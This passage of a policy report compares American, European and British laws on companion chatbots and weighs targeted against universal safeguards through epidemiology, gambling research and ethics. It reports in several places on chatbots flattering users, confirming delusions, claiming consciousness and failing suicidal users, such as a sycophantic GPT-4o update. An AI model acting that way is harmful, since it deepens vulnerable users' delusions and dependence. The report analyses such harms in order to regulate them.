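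| | New York, 2025 | California SB 243, 2025 | California SB 1119, 2026 | New York, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | November 2025 | January 2026 | Mostly July 2027 | January 2027 |
| Whom it protects | All users | All users, with extra duties to known minors | Under-18s | Under-18s |
| Main duties | Regular AI notices, crisis referrals | AI notice if users could be misled, crisis referrals | Time limits, curbs on flattery, risk assessments, audits | Ban on 12 "unsafe" features, age checks |
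| Who can sue | Attorney general | Injured users | Public prosecutors, injured children and their parents | Attorney general |

### Which chatbots count

California's SB 243 covers AI systems that respond in an adaptive, human-like way and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical help, simple voice assistants, and video game characters that can discuss only the game.

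ChatGPT is very likely covered, even though OpenAI sells it as a general assistant, because the test is what a chatbot is capable of and people don't use ChatGPT only for work. Legislators evidently thought so too, since SB 1119 uses the same definition and is officially named Adam's Law, after Adam Raine, who used ChatGPT.

New York's first law is narrower. *Section 1700 Definitions* (New York State Senate, 2025) defines an "AI companion" as a system designed to simulate a human-like relationship by remembering earlier conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotions, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. The definition excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. OpenAI could plausibly argue that ChatGPT falls outside it.

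New York's second law rules out that argument for minors. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) covers any generative AI system that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language. A research or technical assistant is exempt only if it can't respond on other topics.

Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska also have broad definitions, which cover any publicly available AI service that primarily simulates human conversation (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). But a law with a broad definition can leave out the most popular chatbots if it contains a large enough exemption.

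In March 2026, Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* examined similar bills in Arizona, Colorado, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska. All but Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, which could have excluded Google and Meta. Google supported the bills in Arizona, Hawaii and Nebraska, and one of its representatives suggested changes to the Hawaii bill at a hearing.

In September, NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that the tech industry had a large part in drafting many state bills. Some of those bills became law in 2026 and will exempt most of the most popular chatbots. Google didn't answer Transformer's questions about its role. Koustubh Bagchi of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose members include Google and OpenAI, had not seen a model bill but said Google had been "consistent on what they want to see".

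Companies often suggest wording for bills that affect them, so Google's involvement is not in itself a scandal. But the exemption is hard to defend on safety grounds, because a user can become just as attached to a chatbot inside a search engine or messaging app as to one with its own app.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

All twelve laws require some notice that the chatbot is not human. New York requires one at the start of a conversation, though only once a day, and at least every three hours after that, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). SB 243 requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human. Washington's law goes furthest by requiring companies to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human to any user.

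These notices tell users that a chatbot isn't human, which people with delusions about chatbots usually already know. In the Human Line Project's reports, the most common delusion was that the AI was conscious. Someone who believes this knows they are talking to an AI, and may find it more exciting because it isn't human.

A rule against chatbots claiming to be conscious would address this delusion more directly. Both 2026 laws contain one, but only for children. California requires "reasonable measures" to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, conscious or capable of emotion. New York bans responses that suggest the chatbot is human, is alive or has human emotions.

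### Suicidal users

Under SB 243, a company may not let a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless it has a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. Under the protocol, the company must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. It must also publish details of the protocol and report on its referrals each year. New York requires a similar referral and "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701*.

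A single referral may not be enough. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam Raine to seek help more than 100 times. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require companies to do more than refer a user to help when that user shows repeated or severe signs of crisis. Oregon also requires them to use clinical best practice to decide how a chatbot responds to someone who keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral.

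Several states also require protocols for dangers such as eating disorders, violence to others and severe emotional crises. The protocols for emotional crises might cover some people with psychosis or mania, but Tobey and colleagues mention no state that requires companies to detect either condition.

SB 1119, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), adds duties towards children. If a company concludes that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's (unless this could put the child in serious danger), connect the child directly to a crisis line, or do both. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reported that companies will have to alert parents, but the statute allows the crisis line instead.

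If a company learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot, it must tell a parent if practicable and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years. This could help families like Molly Russell's, who waited years for Instagram to provide data for the inquest into her death. The duty to keep records doesn't entitle parents to read them, but it preserves the evidence for a later request or lawsuit.

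### Breaks, time limits and memory

SB 243 requires a break reminder at least every three hours, but only for users the company knows are minors. SB 1119 replaces the reminder with limits of one hour per session and two hours per day, which only a parent with a linked account can change.

The daily limit applies to all of a company's chatbots together, but a child who reaches it on ChatGPT can switch to another company's chatbot, just as gamblers can get around one operator's limits by switching to another. Neither California nor New York limits how long an adult can talk to a chatbot.

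SB 1119 also seems to leave a gap. It deletes SB 243's special duties to known minors, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January unless they set another date. The replacement duties don't start until 1 July 2027, so California would not require break reminders for children in the first half of that year.

Both states also restrict chatbots' memory, and California's rule is better designed. Under it, a chatbot's memory of a child's earlier conversations is off by default, with some leeway for 16- and 17-year-olds, but companies may still use information "necessary to ensure the child's safety". New York bans the use of anything a minor said about their health or personal life more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session, with no exception for safety. If a 15-year-old mentioned a suicide plan on Monday, the chatbot might have to ignore it on Tuesday. OpenAI's safety summaries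 carry such warnings from one conversation to the next. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law and may be able to fix this.

### Flattery and false intimacy

Both 2026 laws address sycophancy, the behaviour most often blamed for delusional spirals. Companies in California must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from giving a child "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The same requirement covers expressing romantic interest in the child, encouraging the child to rely on the chatbot for emotional support, discouraging breaks, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going.

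New York's list is shorter but stricter. It bans outright flattery and sycophancy towards minors, claims to a personal or professional relationship with them, and responses that prioritize engagement over safety. ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026) quotes the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, calling the law the strongest of its kind in the country.

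Some of the bans may be too broad. New York prohibits responses framed as the chatbot's "personal opinions", even when the user asks for them. A teenager who asks which of two opening paragraphs is better is asking for something close to an opinion. The law also bans unprompted questions about the user's emotions, so a chatbot that asks a miserable 14-year-old whether something is wrong might break it. In LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, says it is unclear where ordinary conversation ends and prohibited behaviour begins.

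Connecticut instead bars a company from offering a companion chatbot to minors if the company could reasonably foresee that the chatbot is capable of certain harmful interactions. Since any language model might occasionally produce something harmful, the law's effect will depend heavily on how courts interpret "capable".

### Checking age

Most of the twelve laws protect minors only when a company knows, or has reason to know, that a user is a minor, which gives companies an incentive not to find out. Colorado and Georgia require companies to make commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, though Georgia does so only where the risk of sexual content justifies it.

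SB 1119 lets companies either find out each user's age, mainly from an age bracket supplied by the user's device or app store, or apply the children's protections to everybody. Few companies will choose the second option, because they would have to limit adults to two hours a day until they knew those users were adults.

In New York, a company may offer the features banned for minors only to users whose age it has checked and who it has no reason to think are minors. It can't just accept a user's claim to be an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that doesn't require government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and it must delete the information afterwards. An adult who declines the check should therefore also get the less flattering version.

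### Risk assessments and audits

From July 2027, companies in California must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, and take reasonable measures to reduce the risks they find. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025 would probably need an assessment. But the company does the assessment itself and doesn't need anyone's approval to release the chatbot, unlike a drug maker changing a formula.

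An independent auditor must check compliance by the start of 2029 and every two years after that. Companies with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The public will see only a summary of each audit. By 2028, California's attorney general must also set up a way for consumers to report incidents, which could provide safety signals if the reports include which model was involved.

The assessments may miss concentrated harm because the law counts psychological harm only if it is severe, reasonably foreseeable and would affect "a reasonable child". A company could argue that a chatbot that destabilises only children with a family history of psychosis does no such harm. The law attaches no such condition to physical harm, which presumably includes suicide. The eggshell-skull rule in injury law gives unusually vulnerable people more protection.

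### Penalties and lawsuits

Under SB 243, anyone injured by a violation, including adults, can claim the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, plus legal fees. SB 1119 lets injured children and their parents sue over failures such as a missing crisis protocol or time limit, but not over a missing audit. Emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

Public prosecutors in California can also seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. If a company negligently failed to apply the time limits to a million children, the maximum would be $5 billion.

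Penalties under New York's 2025 law are far smaller. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day, and users cannot sue under the law, according to National Law Review's *New York enacts legislation regulating algorithmic pricing and AI companions*. A full year of violation would bring a penalty of at most about $5.5 million, a very small sum for OpenAI. The 2026 law allows $25,000 per violation and lets a court order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it.

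Oregon and Washington allow private lawsuits, while Idaho and Georgia leave enforcement to their attorneys general, according to Whiteboard Advisors' *State policymakers move to regulate AI chatbots companions*.

### Europe's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

The European Union has no law specifically on companion chatbots, but Article 5(1)(b) of its AI Act bans AI systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. The ban has applied since February 2025, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

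A regulator would have to prove that a chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to a person's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", that this materially distorted the person's behaviour, and that the distortion caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. It would not have to prove that the company intended the distortion, because the effect is enough.

Children are clearly covered, and people with schizophrenia probably are, since disability includes long-term mental impairments. Many other users at risk are not. The mother short of sleep with an eight-week-old baby fits none of the three categories. The federal employee about to lose a job might fit one, because the European Commission's guidelines accept that temporary unemployment can count. The guidelines exclude loneliness because anyone may experience it. A first episode of psychosis is also doubtful, because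 nobody yet knows whether the impairment will last.

The word "exploits" could also be an obstacle, because a company whose chatbot flatters everyone equally can argue that it takes advantage of nobody in particular. Article 5(1)(a), a neighbouring ban, protects everyone but requires proof of a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

Under American law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, and regulators judge intent largely by what the maker claims. Device makers generally need FDA authorisation for risky devices and must report deaths and serious injuries. Researchers lack such reports for chatbots.

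Michelle Tarver, who directs the FDA's centre for medical devices, told an advisory committee in November 2025 that the agency had authorised more than 1,200 devices that use AI. None of them used generative AI for a mental health condition. Worst Pills, Best Pills (2026), a newsletter from the consumer group Public Citizen, reported that the FDA had not approved an AI psychotherapy chatbot by early February 2026. Public Citizen wants the agency to require at least two randomised trials before it approves such a chatbot.

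Companies can avoid these rules by not claiming to treat anything, even though many people use chatbots for their mental health. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not for diagnosis. The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that such products are medical devices however companies market them. This argument is reasonable for a service that reads people's medical records and test results, but much weaker for an ordinary chatbot talking to someone who is ill.

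Illinois has banned unlicensed AI therapy chatbots, and Utah requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to disclose certain information to users, according to MLex. SB 1119 requires companies to try to stop a chatbot from diagnosing or treating a child unless the FDA regulates it as a medical device for that purpose.

### Britain and the US Congress

Britain's Online Safety Act predates most worries about chatbots. Ofcom has said the Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another or if it searches several websites, so a chatbot that talks privately to one person may fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would make all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content. Encouraging suicide is a crime in Britain, so those duties would cover a chatbot that does so, but not one that tells a frightened man his neighbours are spying on him.

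The United States has no federal law on chatbots, and the main bills would protect children. The CHATBOT Act, led by Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Brian Schatz, a Democrat, would require companies to build family accounts that let parents control how their children use chatbots, according to Axios' *Congress ramps up bipartisan AI efforts* (2026). The GUARD Act, which another bipartisan pair of senators introduced in October 2025, would bar companion chatbots for minors. Bills that don't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse.

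Congress could also override state laws. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, but his administration asked Congress to leave in place state laws that protect children from harmful chatbots, as MultiState's *AI Chatbot Regulation for Minors Gains Bipartisan Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports. So the few protections for adults are probably the most likely to disappear.

### An adult with a delusion

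Suppose a 40-year-old man in San Francisco has slept badly for a week and believes that ChatGPT has become conscious and chosen him for a mission. SB 243 probably doesn't entitle him to a notice, because a reasonable person wouldn't mistake ChatGPT for a human. He hasn't mentioned suicide, so the law doesn't require a referral. SB 1119 doesn't apply to him. If he were in New York, and ChatGPT counted as an AI companion under that state's 2025 law, he would see a notice every three hours.

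His case is closer than a teenager's would be to the typical report collected by the Human Line Project, and many of the people in these reports had no recorded psychiatric diagnosis. A law that applies only to minors or to people who express suicidal thoughts will not cover most of the people in these reports.

Lawmakers have good reasons to deal with suicide first. It is irreversible, a suicidal statement is easier to recognise than a delusion, and showing someone a hotline number by mistake does little harm. But these reasons don't explain why the rules against flattery and claims of consciousness protect only users under 18.

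### Why lawmakers began with children

Much of the pressure for these laws came from bereaved parents. Cynthia Montoya, whose 13-year-old daughter Juliana died by suicide in 2023 after using Character.AI's chatbots, approached Colorado legislators about making chatbots safer for minors. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, read a letter from a California mother when signing the 2026 law. Steve Padilla, the state senator who wrote SB 243, said Adam Raine's death felt especially personal to him, according to Tech Policy Press' *States step in where Congress stalls on AI safeguards for kids*.

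Children can't be expected to judge a product's risks for themselves, and both American political parties support protecting them. Courts give states more room to restrict what children see than what adults see, so a ban on chatbots flattering adults would be much harder to defend against a free speech challenge.

### Objections

The technology industry's main complaint is about privacy. Bagchi told Transformer that companies can't verify that a user is a minor "without being privacy invasive". New York's requirement to delete the data and California's use of age brackets from devices reduce the intrusion considerably but don't eliminate it, because a company can't identify children without also checking adults.

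Free speech is a more serious objection. Axios reports that many state laws on children's online safety have failed in court on First Amendment grounds. New York's bans on opinions and emotional appeals regulate what a chatbot may express, so they are the most likely to be struck down if judges accept that a chatbot's output is speech. Time limits and factual notices should be easier to defend.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued that California's new social media law would cut young people off from "essential information and experiences". The same worry applies to chatbots, since some teenagers are afraid to ask anyone else about abuse at home. SB 1119 expressly allows a chatbot to give children information about abuse, neglect and bullying, and two hours a day is ample for that. The greater danger is that an alert will reach an abusive parent. The law forbids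 alerts that could put the child in serious danger, but the company may have no way of knowing whether a parent is abusive.

Business groups also object to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) called the bill an important step in the right direction but opposed an early version unless it was amended. OpenAI supported the final version. Businesses have long argued that letting individuals sue encourages frivolous claims. If individuals can't sue, enforcement depends on the attorney general, and Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, points out that many attorneys general lack the staff and money to enforce the law.

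## Should rules single out vulnerable users or change the product for everyone?

There are two ways a law could protect the 40-year-old who believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission. A *targeted measure*, such as a time limit for people diagnosed with schizophrenia, applies only to users identified as at risk. A *universal measure*, such as making ChatGPT less flattering, changes the product for every user. Universal measures seem better as the main protection for chatbot users, provided they don't make the product much worse for everyone else, because nobody can identify most of the people who will be harmed. Targeted measures make sense where misidentifying a user does little damage or where users have chosen the measures in advance.

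### Rose's two strategies

The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described this choice in 1985, mainly with heart disease in mind. A high-risk strategy identifies and treats the people most likely to fall ill. A population strategy tries to lower everyone's risk, for instance by changing a whole country's diet.

The high-risk strategy suits the way doctors work, since the patient has a good reason to follow the advice and everyone else can carry on as before. But it depends on predicting who will get sick, and those predictions are usually poor. It also leaves the cause of the disease in place, so doctors have to find and treat susceptible people in every generation.

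Rose used figures on Down's syndrome to show that many people at low risk can produce more cases than a few at high risk. Mothers aged 40 or over were about 20 times as likely as mothers under 30 to have a baby with the condition, but they had only 13% of the affected babies. Mothers under 30 had 51%, because they had 78% of all babies. A population strategy may therefore prevent more illness, although most of the people asked to change would have stayed well anyway. Rose used the term "prevention paradox" for a measure that does a great deal for a population but very little for each person in it.

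In the invented example of the app, about 10,000 of 100 million users suffer a grave injury each year. Here are two ways in which the risk could be distributed:

| | Risk spread out | Risk concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk for the 1 million most vulnerable users | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| Injuries among them | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Yearly risk for the other 99 million | 0.007% | 0.001% |
| Injuries among them | 6,930 | 990 |
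| Injuries prevented by a perfect targeted measure | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| Injuries prevented by halving everyone's risk | 4,965 | 4,995 |

In the first column, the vulnerable users face 43 times the risk of the others but account for only 30% of injuries. A group that makes up 1% of users suffers half the injuries only if its members face 99 times the risk of everyone else. Reactions to abacavir were even more concentrated than the injuries in the second column. Almost all confirmed reactions occurred in carriers of one gene variant, so a test for that variant worked very well.

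The limited evidence on chatbots points towards the first column. Among people who reported their own experience to the Human Line Project, 8% had a psychotic disorder, compared with about 0.4% of the general population. If the reports were representative, people with such a disorder would face roughly 20 times the risk of others, but a safeguard for them alone would miss 92% of those harmed. The reports aren't representative, and people who don't realise they are psychotic are unlikely to file one, so the true share may be well above 8%.

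Rose also warned that a cause is hard to detect when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers who compared people with and without lung cancer would conclude that the disease was genetic. Likewise, if every popular chatbot flatters its users, researchers who compare harmed and unharmed users will find differences in sleeplessness, isolation and family history, but will miss the effect of the flattery.

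The population strategy can also do harm, because when each person stands to gain very little, even a tiny risk can outweigh the benefit. In a World Health Organization trial, the cholesterol-lowering drug clofibrate seems to have killed more people than it saved, though its fatal complications struck only about one patient in 1,000 a year. Rose therefore wanted stronger evidence for adding something new, such as a drug, than for removing a harmful exposure, such as smoking. By that reasoning, training a chatbot not to flatter needs less evidence than sending new warnings to a billion people. The analogy is loose, though, because a chatbot has no natural state to restore, and some users say a validating one helped them.

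### The dispute over gambling

Whether the prevention paradox holds for gambling depends on how researchers count harm. Matthew Browne and other Australian researchers listed 72 possible harms, from reduced savings to bankruptcy, and asked people how much such harms would reduce their quality of life. *What is the harm?* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2017) put the loss at 14% for low-risk gamblers, 29% for moderate-risk gamblers and 44% for problem gamblers. By this method, low-risk gamblers bore the largest total loss because there are so many of them.

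Delfabbro and King (2017), in *Prevention paradox logic and problem gambling*, objected that such studies put some gamblers in the wrong risk group, treat some behaviour as harm and set the threshold for harm too low. They added that yes-or-no questions do not show how often the worst-affected gamblers suffer each harm. Delfabbro, King and Georgiou (2020), in *Opportunity Cost and Gambling*, examined the ten harms that low-risk gamblers reported most often. Six were ordinary choices about money or time, like those made by someone who goes to a football match every week. They included saving less (21.0% of low-risk gamblers) and spending less on other recreation (19.7%).

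Browne and Rockloff (2017), in *The dangers of conflating gambling-related harm with disordered gambling*, replied that harm is a matter of degree and that researchers shouldn't decide in advance which harms are trivial. People who rated the harms could answer that a harm made no difference to quality of life. Browne and Rockloff conceded that the stigma of gambling might raise ratings of mild harm, and that a full account would also include the benefits of gambling.

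More evidence has helped both sides. *Prevalence of gambling-related harm provides evidence for the prevention paradox* (Browne and Rockloff, 2018), a survey of 1,524 gamblers, found that most of the 72 harms it measured occurred more often outside the problem-gambling group than within it. These included job loss and domestic violence, which are clearly harms rather than ordinary choices. According to *The Evolution of Gambling-Related Harm Measurement* (Browne, Rawat and colleagues, 2021), people who report even one harm from a ten-item version of the list have lower well-being than those who report none, though unhappy people may also gamble more.

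The Massachusetts Gaming Commission's *Gambling Harms and the Prevention Paradox in Massachusetts* (2021) covers 5,852 people who gambled at least once a month. Of the four severity groups, the three less severe ones reported 72.9% of all harms. But the most severe group made up at least 90% of the people with nine or more harms, and less than a third of those with one, two or three harms.

Australian researchers later used a different method. They asked 2,603 gamblers about their own health and compared those with and without gambling problems, after adjusting for other illnesses and social differences. Low-risk gamblers had no detectable loss. Here is what the two methods imply for an invented population of 100 low-risk, 40 moderate-risk and 10 problem gamblers:

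| | Loss per person, imagined harms | Share of total harm | Loss per person, own health | Share of total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 low-risk gamblers | 0.14 | 47% | 0.005 | 14% |
| 40 moderate-risk gamblers | 0.29 | 39% | 0.051 | 58% |
| 10 problem gamblers | 0.44 | 15% | 0.099 | 28% |

The methods measure loss differently, so only each group's share of the harm can be compared. Most of the harm falls outside the worst-affected group by either method, as Browne argues. But the newer method's results support Delfabbro and King's suspicion that low-risk gamblers lose little, and place most of the harm among moderate-risk gamblers. Britain's Gambling Commission also considers its survey results consistent with the paradox.

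This dispute matters less for psychosis and suicide, which are grave by any measure, but it would matter a great deal for emotional reliance on chatbots. Someone who talks to ChatGPT instead of going to the pub may simply prefer ChatGPT, and counting every such choice as harm would mean classifying millions of people as victims.

A universal measure can also reach the people at greatest risk. Kesaite and colleagues cite a Norwegian study which found that young people gambled less often after slot machines stopped accepting banknotes in 2006, whether their previous level of gambling had been low, intermediate or high.

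### Helping those who err at little cost to others

Economists and lawyers have proposed a test for rules of this kind. Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, call a rule asymmetrically paternalistic if it greatly helps people who make mistakes and costs everyone else little or nothing. They count a rule as beneficial overall if

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

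p is the share of consumers who make the mistake, B is the benefit to each of them, and C is the cost to each of the others. The rule costs I to implement and changes companies' profits by ΔΠ, which is often negative. Both I and ΔΠ must be amounts per consumer for the sum to work. A rule can pass this test without being asymmetric, because a large enough B makes up for a large C.

In the invented example of the app, p is one in 10,000, and each injured user loses 80 points on the wellbeing scale. The table below uses made-up costs and success rates, and leaves out I and ΔΠ:

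| | Injuries prevented | B | C | p × B | (1 − p) × C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break reminder that rarely works | 5% | 4 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0010 | −0.0006 |
| Break reminder that often works | 20% | 16 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0010 | +0.0006 |
| Less flattering replies | 50% | 40 | 0.003 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 | +0.0010 |
| Ban | 100% | 80 | 1 | 0.0080 | 0.9999 | −0.99 |

Even a reminder that barely burdens each user fails unless it prevents about one injury in eight, because so many people who don't need it have to dismiss it. It may prevent fewer, since a prompt to set a deposit limit made no difference to losses in the gambling trial. Less flattering replies pass, although they burden other users three times as much as a reminder. The ban fails by a wide margin even without counting lost profits, and would pass only if the app injured more than one user in 81.

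When a rule saves a problem gambler £1,000, the operator loses about £1,000. If a cost-benefit analysis counts both amounts, they cancel out, and only the debt, depression and divorce that the rule prevents can justify it. A regulator could reasonably refuse to count profits from customers who have lost control of their gambling.

Camerer and colleagues were writing about people who misjudge their own interests, and someone who becomes psychotic hasn't exactly made a mistake. The same calculation applies, and the usual objection to paternalism is weaker, since a person in the middle of a delusion isn't well placed to weigh the risks.

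The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is best known for defending nudges, which steer people without taking away any options. In *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*, he writes that people who reject a nudge may have good reasons, but that very strong evidence may justify mandates and bans. He suggests that George Loewenstein, one of Camerer's co-authors in 2003, has come to favour more coercive rules.

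### Flashing images on television

Limits on flashing images show that a universal measure can work well. In 1997, a Pokémon cartoon on Japanese television showed red and blue light flashing 12 times a second for six seconds, and 685 children went to hospital. About one person in 4,000 has photosensitive epilepsy, according to *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy*. Doctors seldom test for it, so some people don't know they have it until a screen sets off their first seizure, and a warning to people with the condition wouldn't help them.

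The International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, recommends in *Guidance for the reduction of photosensitive epileptic seizures caused by television* (2023) that a programme contain no more than three flashes in any one second if they fill more than a quarter of the screen. The recommendation isn't binding, but national regulators can impose their own duties. In Britain, the Ofcom (2019) broadcasting code requires television companies to keep the risk to photosensitive viewers low, except where following the technical guidance isn't reasonably practicable.

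Other viewers lose almost nothing under the limits except the occasional strobe effect. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* reports that seizures linked to television fell in Japan after the rules took effect, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

*Regulations* (Harding and Takahashi, 2004) considers protecting only photosensitive viewers as an alternative. That would do nothing for a child who hasn't yet had a first seizure. But the universal limits don't protect everyone either. The ITU accepts that stricter limits would spoil the picture for the majority, and suggests that the few most sensitive viewers use filters on their own screens to supplement the universal limits.

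A rule against confirming delusions could work in much the same way. It would apply to every conversation, but few people would notice it unless they voiced a delusion, and nobody would have to disclose a diagnosis or appear on a list of vulnerable users. Compliance would be harder to measure, because even clinicians often disagree about whether a chatbot's reply is acceptable, whereas software can count flashes before a programme goes out. A chatbot could also wrongly apply the rule to a novelist writing about a paranoid character.

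### Can many small benefits outweigh a few grave harms?

The inequality adds everyone's gains and losses together, which many philosophers think can be wrong. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines that Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks, but rescuing him would mean interrupting the broadcast for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. In his view, we should compare Jones's complaint with each viewer's separately, and no viewer's is nearly as serious.

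In response to arguments of this kind, Alastair Norcross said that most people accept speed limits that are convenient for everyone but result in some deaths. Derek Parfit objected that comparing people one at a time leads to implausible conclusions when the smaller harms aren't trivial. It could require us to spare one person a great deal of pain when we could have spared each of a million others nearly as much.

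Speed limits differ from the transmitter room because nobody knows in advance who will die. Each driver gets the convenience and a small share of the risk, and may reasonably accept both. Most chatbot users are in a similar position to drivers. The case is closer to the transmitter room when a company can see from a conversation that a particular man is planning to kill himself. His claim to help is then much stronger than other users' claim to uninterrupted service. People with schizophrenia are in between, because they face a higher risk than other users and don't necessarily get more in return.

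A policy that benefits each person only slightly can still prevent grave harm. John's *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine* discusses policies such as minimum alcohol prices and routine statins, which reduce each person's risk by a tiny amount. If a policy spares 10,000 people a one in 10,000 chance of death, it saves one life on average, although nobody will ever know which person it saved.

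Developers usually have to choose between a more flattering chatbot and a less flattering one, and seldom between saving a user's life and keeping the chatbot available to everyone else. Scanlon's view and the inequality would both support the less flattering chatbot if it prevented even a modest number of psychotic episodes. They would lead to different conclusions about a ban, unless chatbots also prevent some grave harms.

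### Adults with a diagnosis

A woman who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and been well for the last 10 may use a chatbot to write job applications. If a law restricted her access because of her diagnosis, she would lose a tool her colleagues take for granted, and might have to explain why. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) says that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. People with mental illness have good reason to care about this, because others have often made decisions for them in the name of protection.

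Such a law would also restrict 99 people for each one it protected if 1% of people with a psychotic disorder came to serious harm from chatbots each year, and the true rate may be far lower. It would require companies to hold lists of users with mental illness, which could leak. Users would learn not to mention a diagnosis, and the chatbot would be less likely to respond carefully to them.

Rules can protect vulnerable users and still respect their autonomy. Some people with bipolar disorder write instructions while they are well about how others should treat them during an episode. A chatbot could similarly let a user block night-time conversations and require three days' notice to lift the block, so that she couldn't undo it in the first hours of a manic episode. GAMSTOP already makes gamblers' self-exclusion binding, and few people regard that as discrimination, because the gamblers chose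 it themselves.

A measure that applies to everyone avoids singling anyone out, but it also limits the choices of adults who understand the risk and want a warm, agreeable companion. That drawback is a reason to let informed adults change a chatbot's tone, but a weaker reason to let them choose a chatbot that confirms delusions, since hardly anyone would knowingly ask for that.

### What the same people stand to gain

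Chatbots may also help people with mental illness. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College, with 210 adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Half of them could use Therabot for four weeks, and the rest went on a waiting list. Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among users with depression, and anxiety symptoms fell by an average of 31% among users with anxiety. Both improvements were significantly larger than in the waiting-list group.

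This is a large effect, but people on a waiting list know they are getting no treatment, which tends to make any therapy look good. Staff also monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed in danger, which doesn't happen in most conversations with ChatGPT. The trial excluded people with psychosis or mania.

Older chatbots, many of them scripted, had more mixed results. Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave 70 students either a chatbot called Woebot or an e-book about depression for two weeks. Depression fell more in the Woebot group than in the e-book group, but anxiety did not. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pooled 15 randomised trials and found a moderate reduction in depression, with no clear effect on overall well-being.

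The evidence about companion chatbots is weaker. Maples and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner, and 30 of them (3%) said it had stopped them from thinking about suicide. The survey had no comparison group and included only people who had kept using Replika. Even so, if Replika saved a few of those 30 people, a ban would also cause grave harms, which would have to be weighed against the harms it prevented.

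Chatbots can also weaken false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot set up to change their minds. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A conspiracy theory isn't a clinical delusion, and delusions are much harder to shift. But the same technology that helped Allan Brooks believe in a mathematical breakthrough can evidently weaken a belief when a developer designs it to.

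These results count against barring people with mental illness from chatbots. About one adult in 20 has depression, so a ban on anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis would exclude more than ten people with depression for each person with a psychotic disorder. But the results don't justify flattery, because the Dartmouth team trained Therabot on conversations that mental health experts helped write, while consumer chatbots learn partly from users' approval.

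### Comparing the regimes

The next table compares how regulators handle medicines, gambling and social media with the position of chatbots. The medicines column covers prescription drugs, and the gambling column covers Great Britain.

| | Medicines | Gambling | Social media | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can spot the user at risk? | The doctor, sometimes with a test | The operator, from bets and deposits | The platform, from behaviour, though most laws rely on age | The developer, from conversations, with many false alarms |
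| Is there a gatekeeper? | Yes, the prescriber | Yes, the operator, which has a conflict of interest | Only age checks | Only age checks |
| Does the product stay the same? | Yes | Mostly | No | No |
| Does the seller profit from harmful use? | Hardly | Yes, heavily | Probably, through advertising | Unclear |
| Who must prove what? | The maker must prove before sale that benefits outweigh risks | The operator must show that it watched for harm and acted | The company must assess its own risks in Europe, while plaintiffs must prove harm in American courts | Usually the injured user must prove that the chatbot was defective and contributed to the harm |

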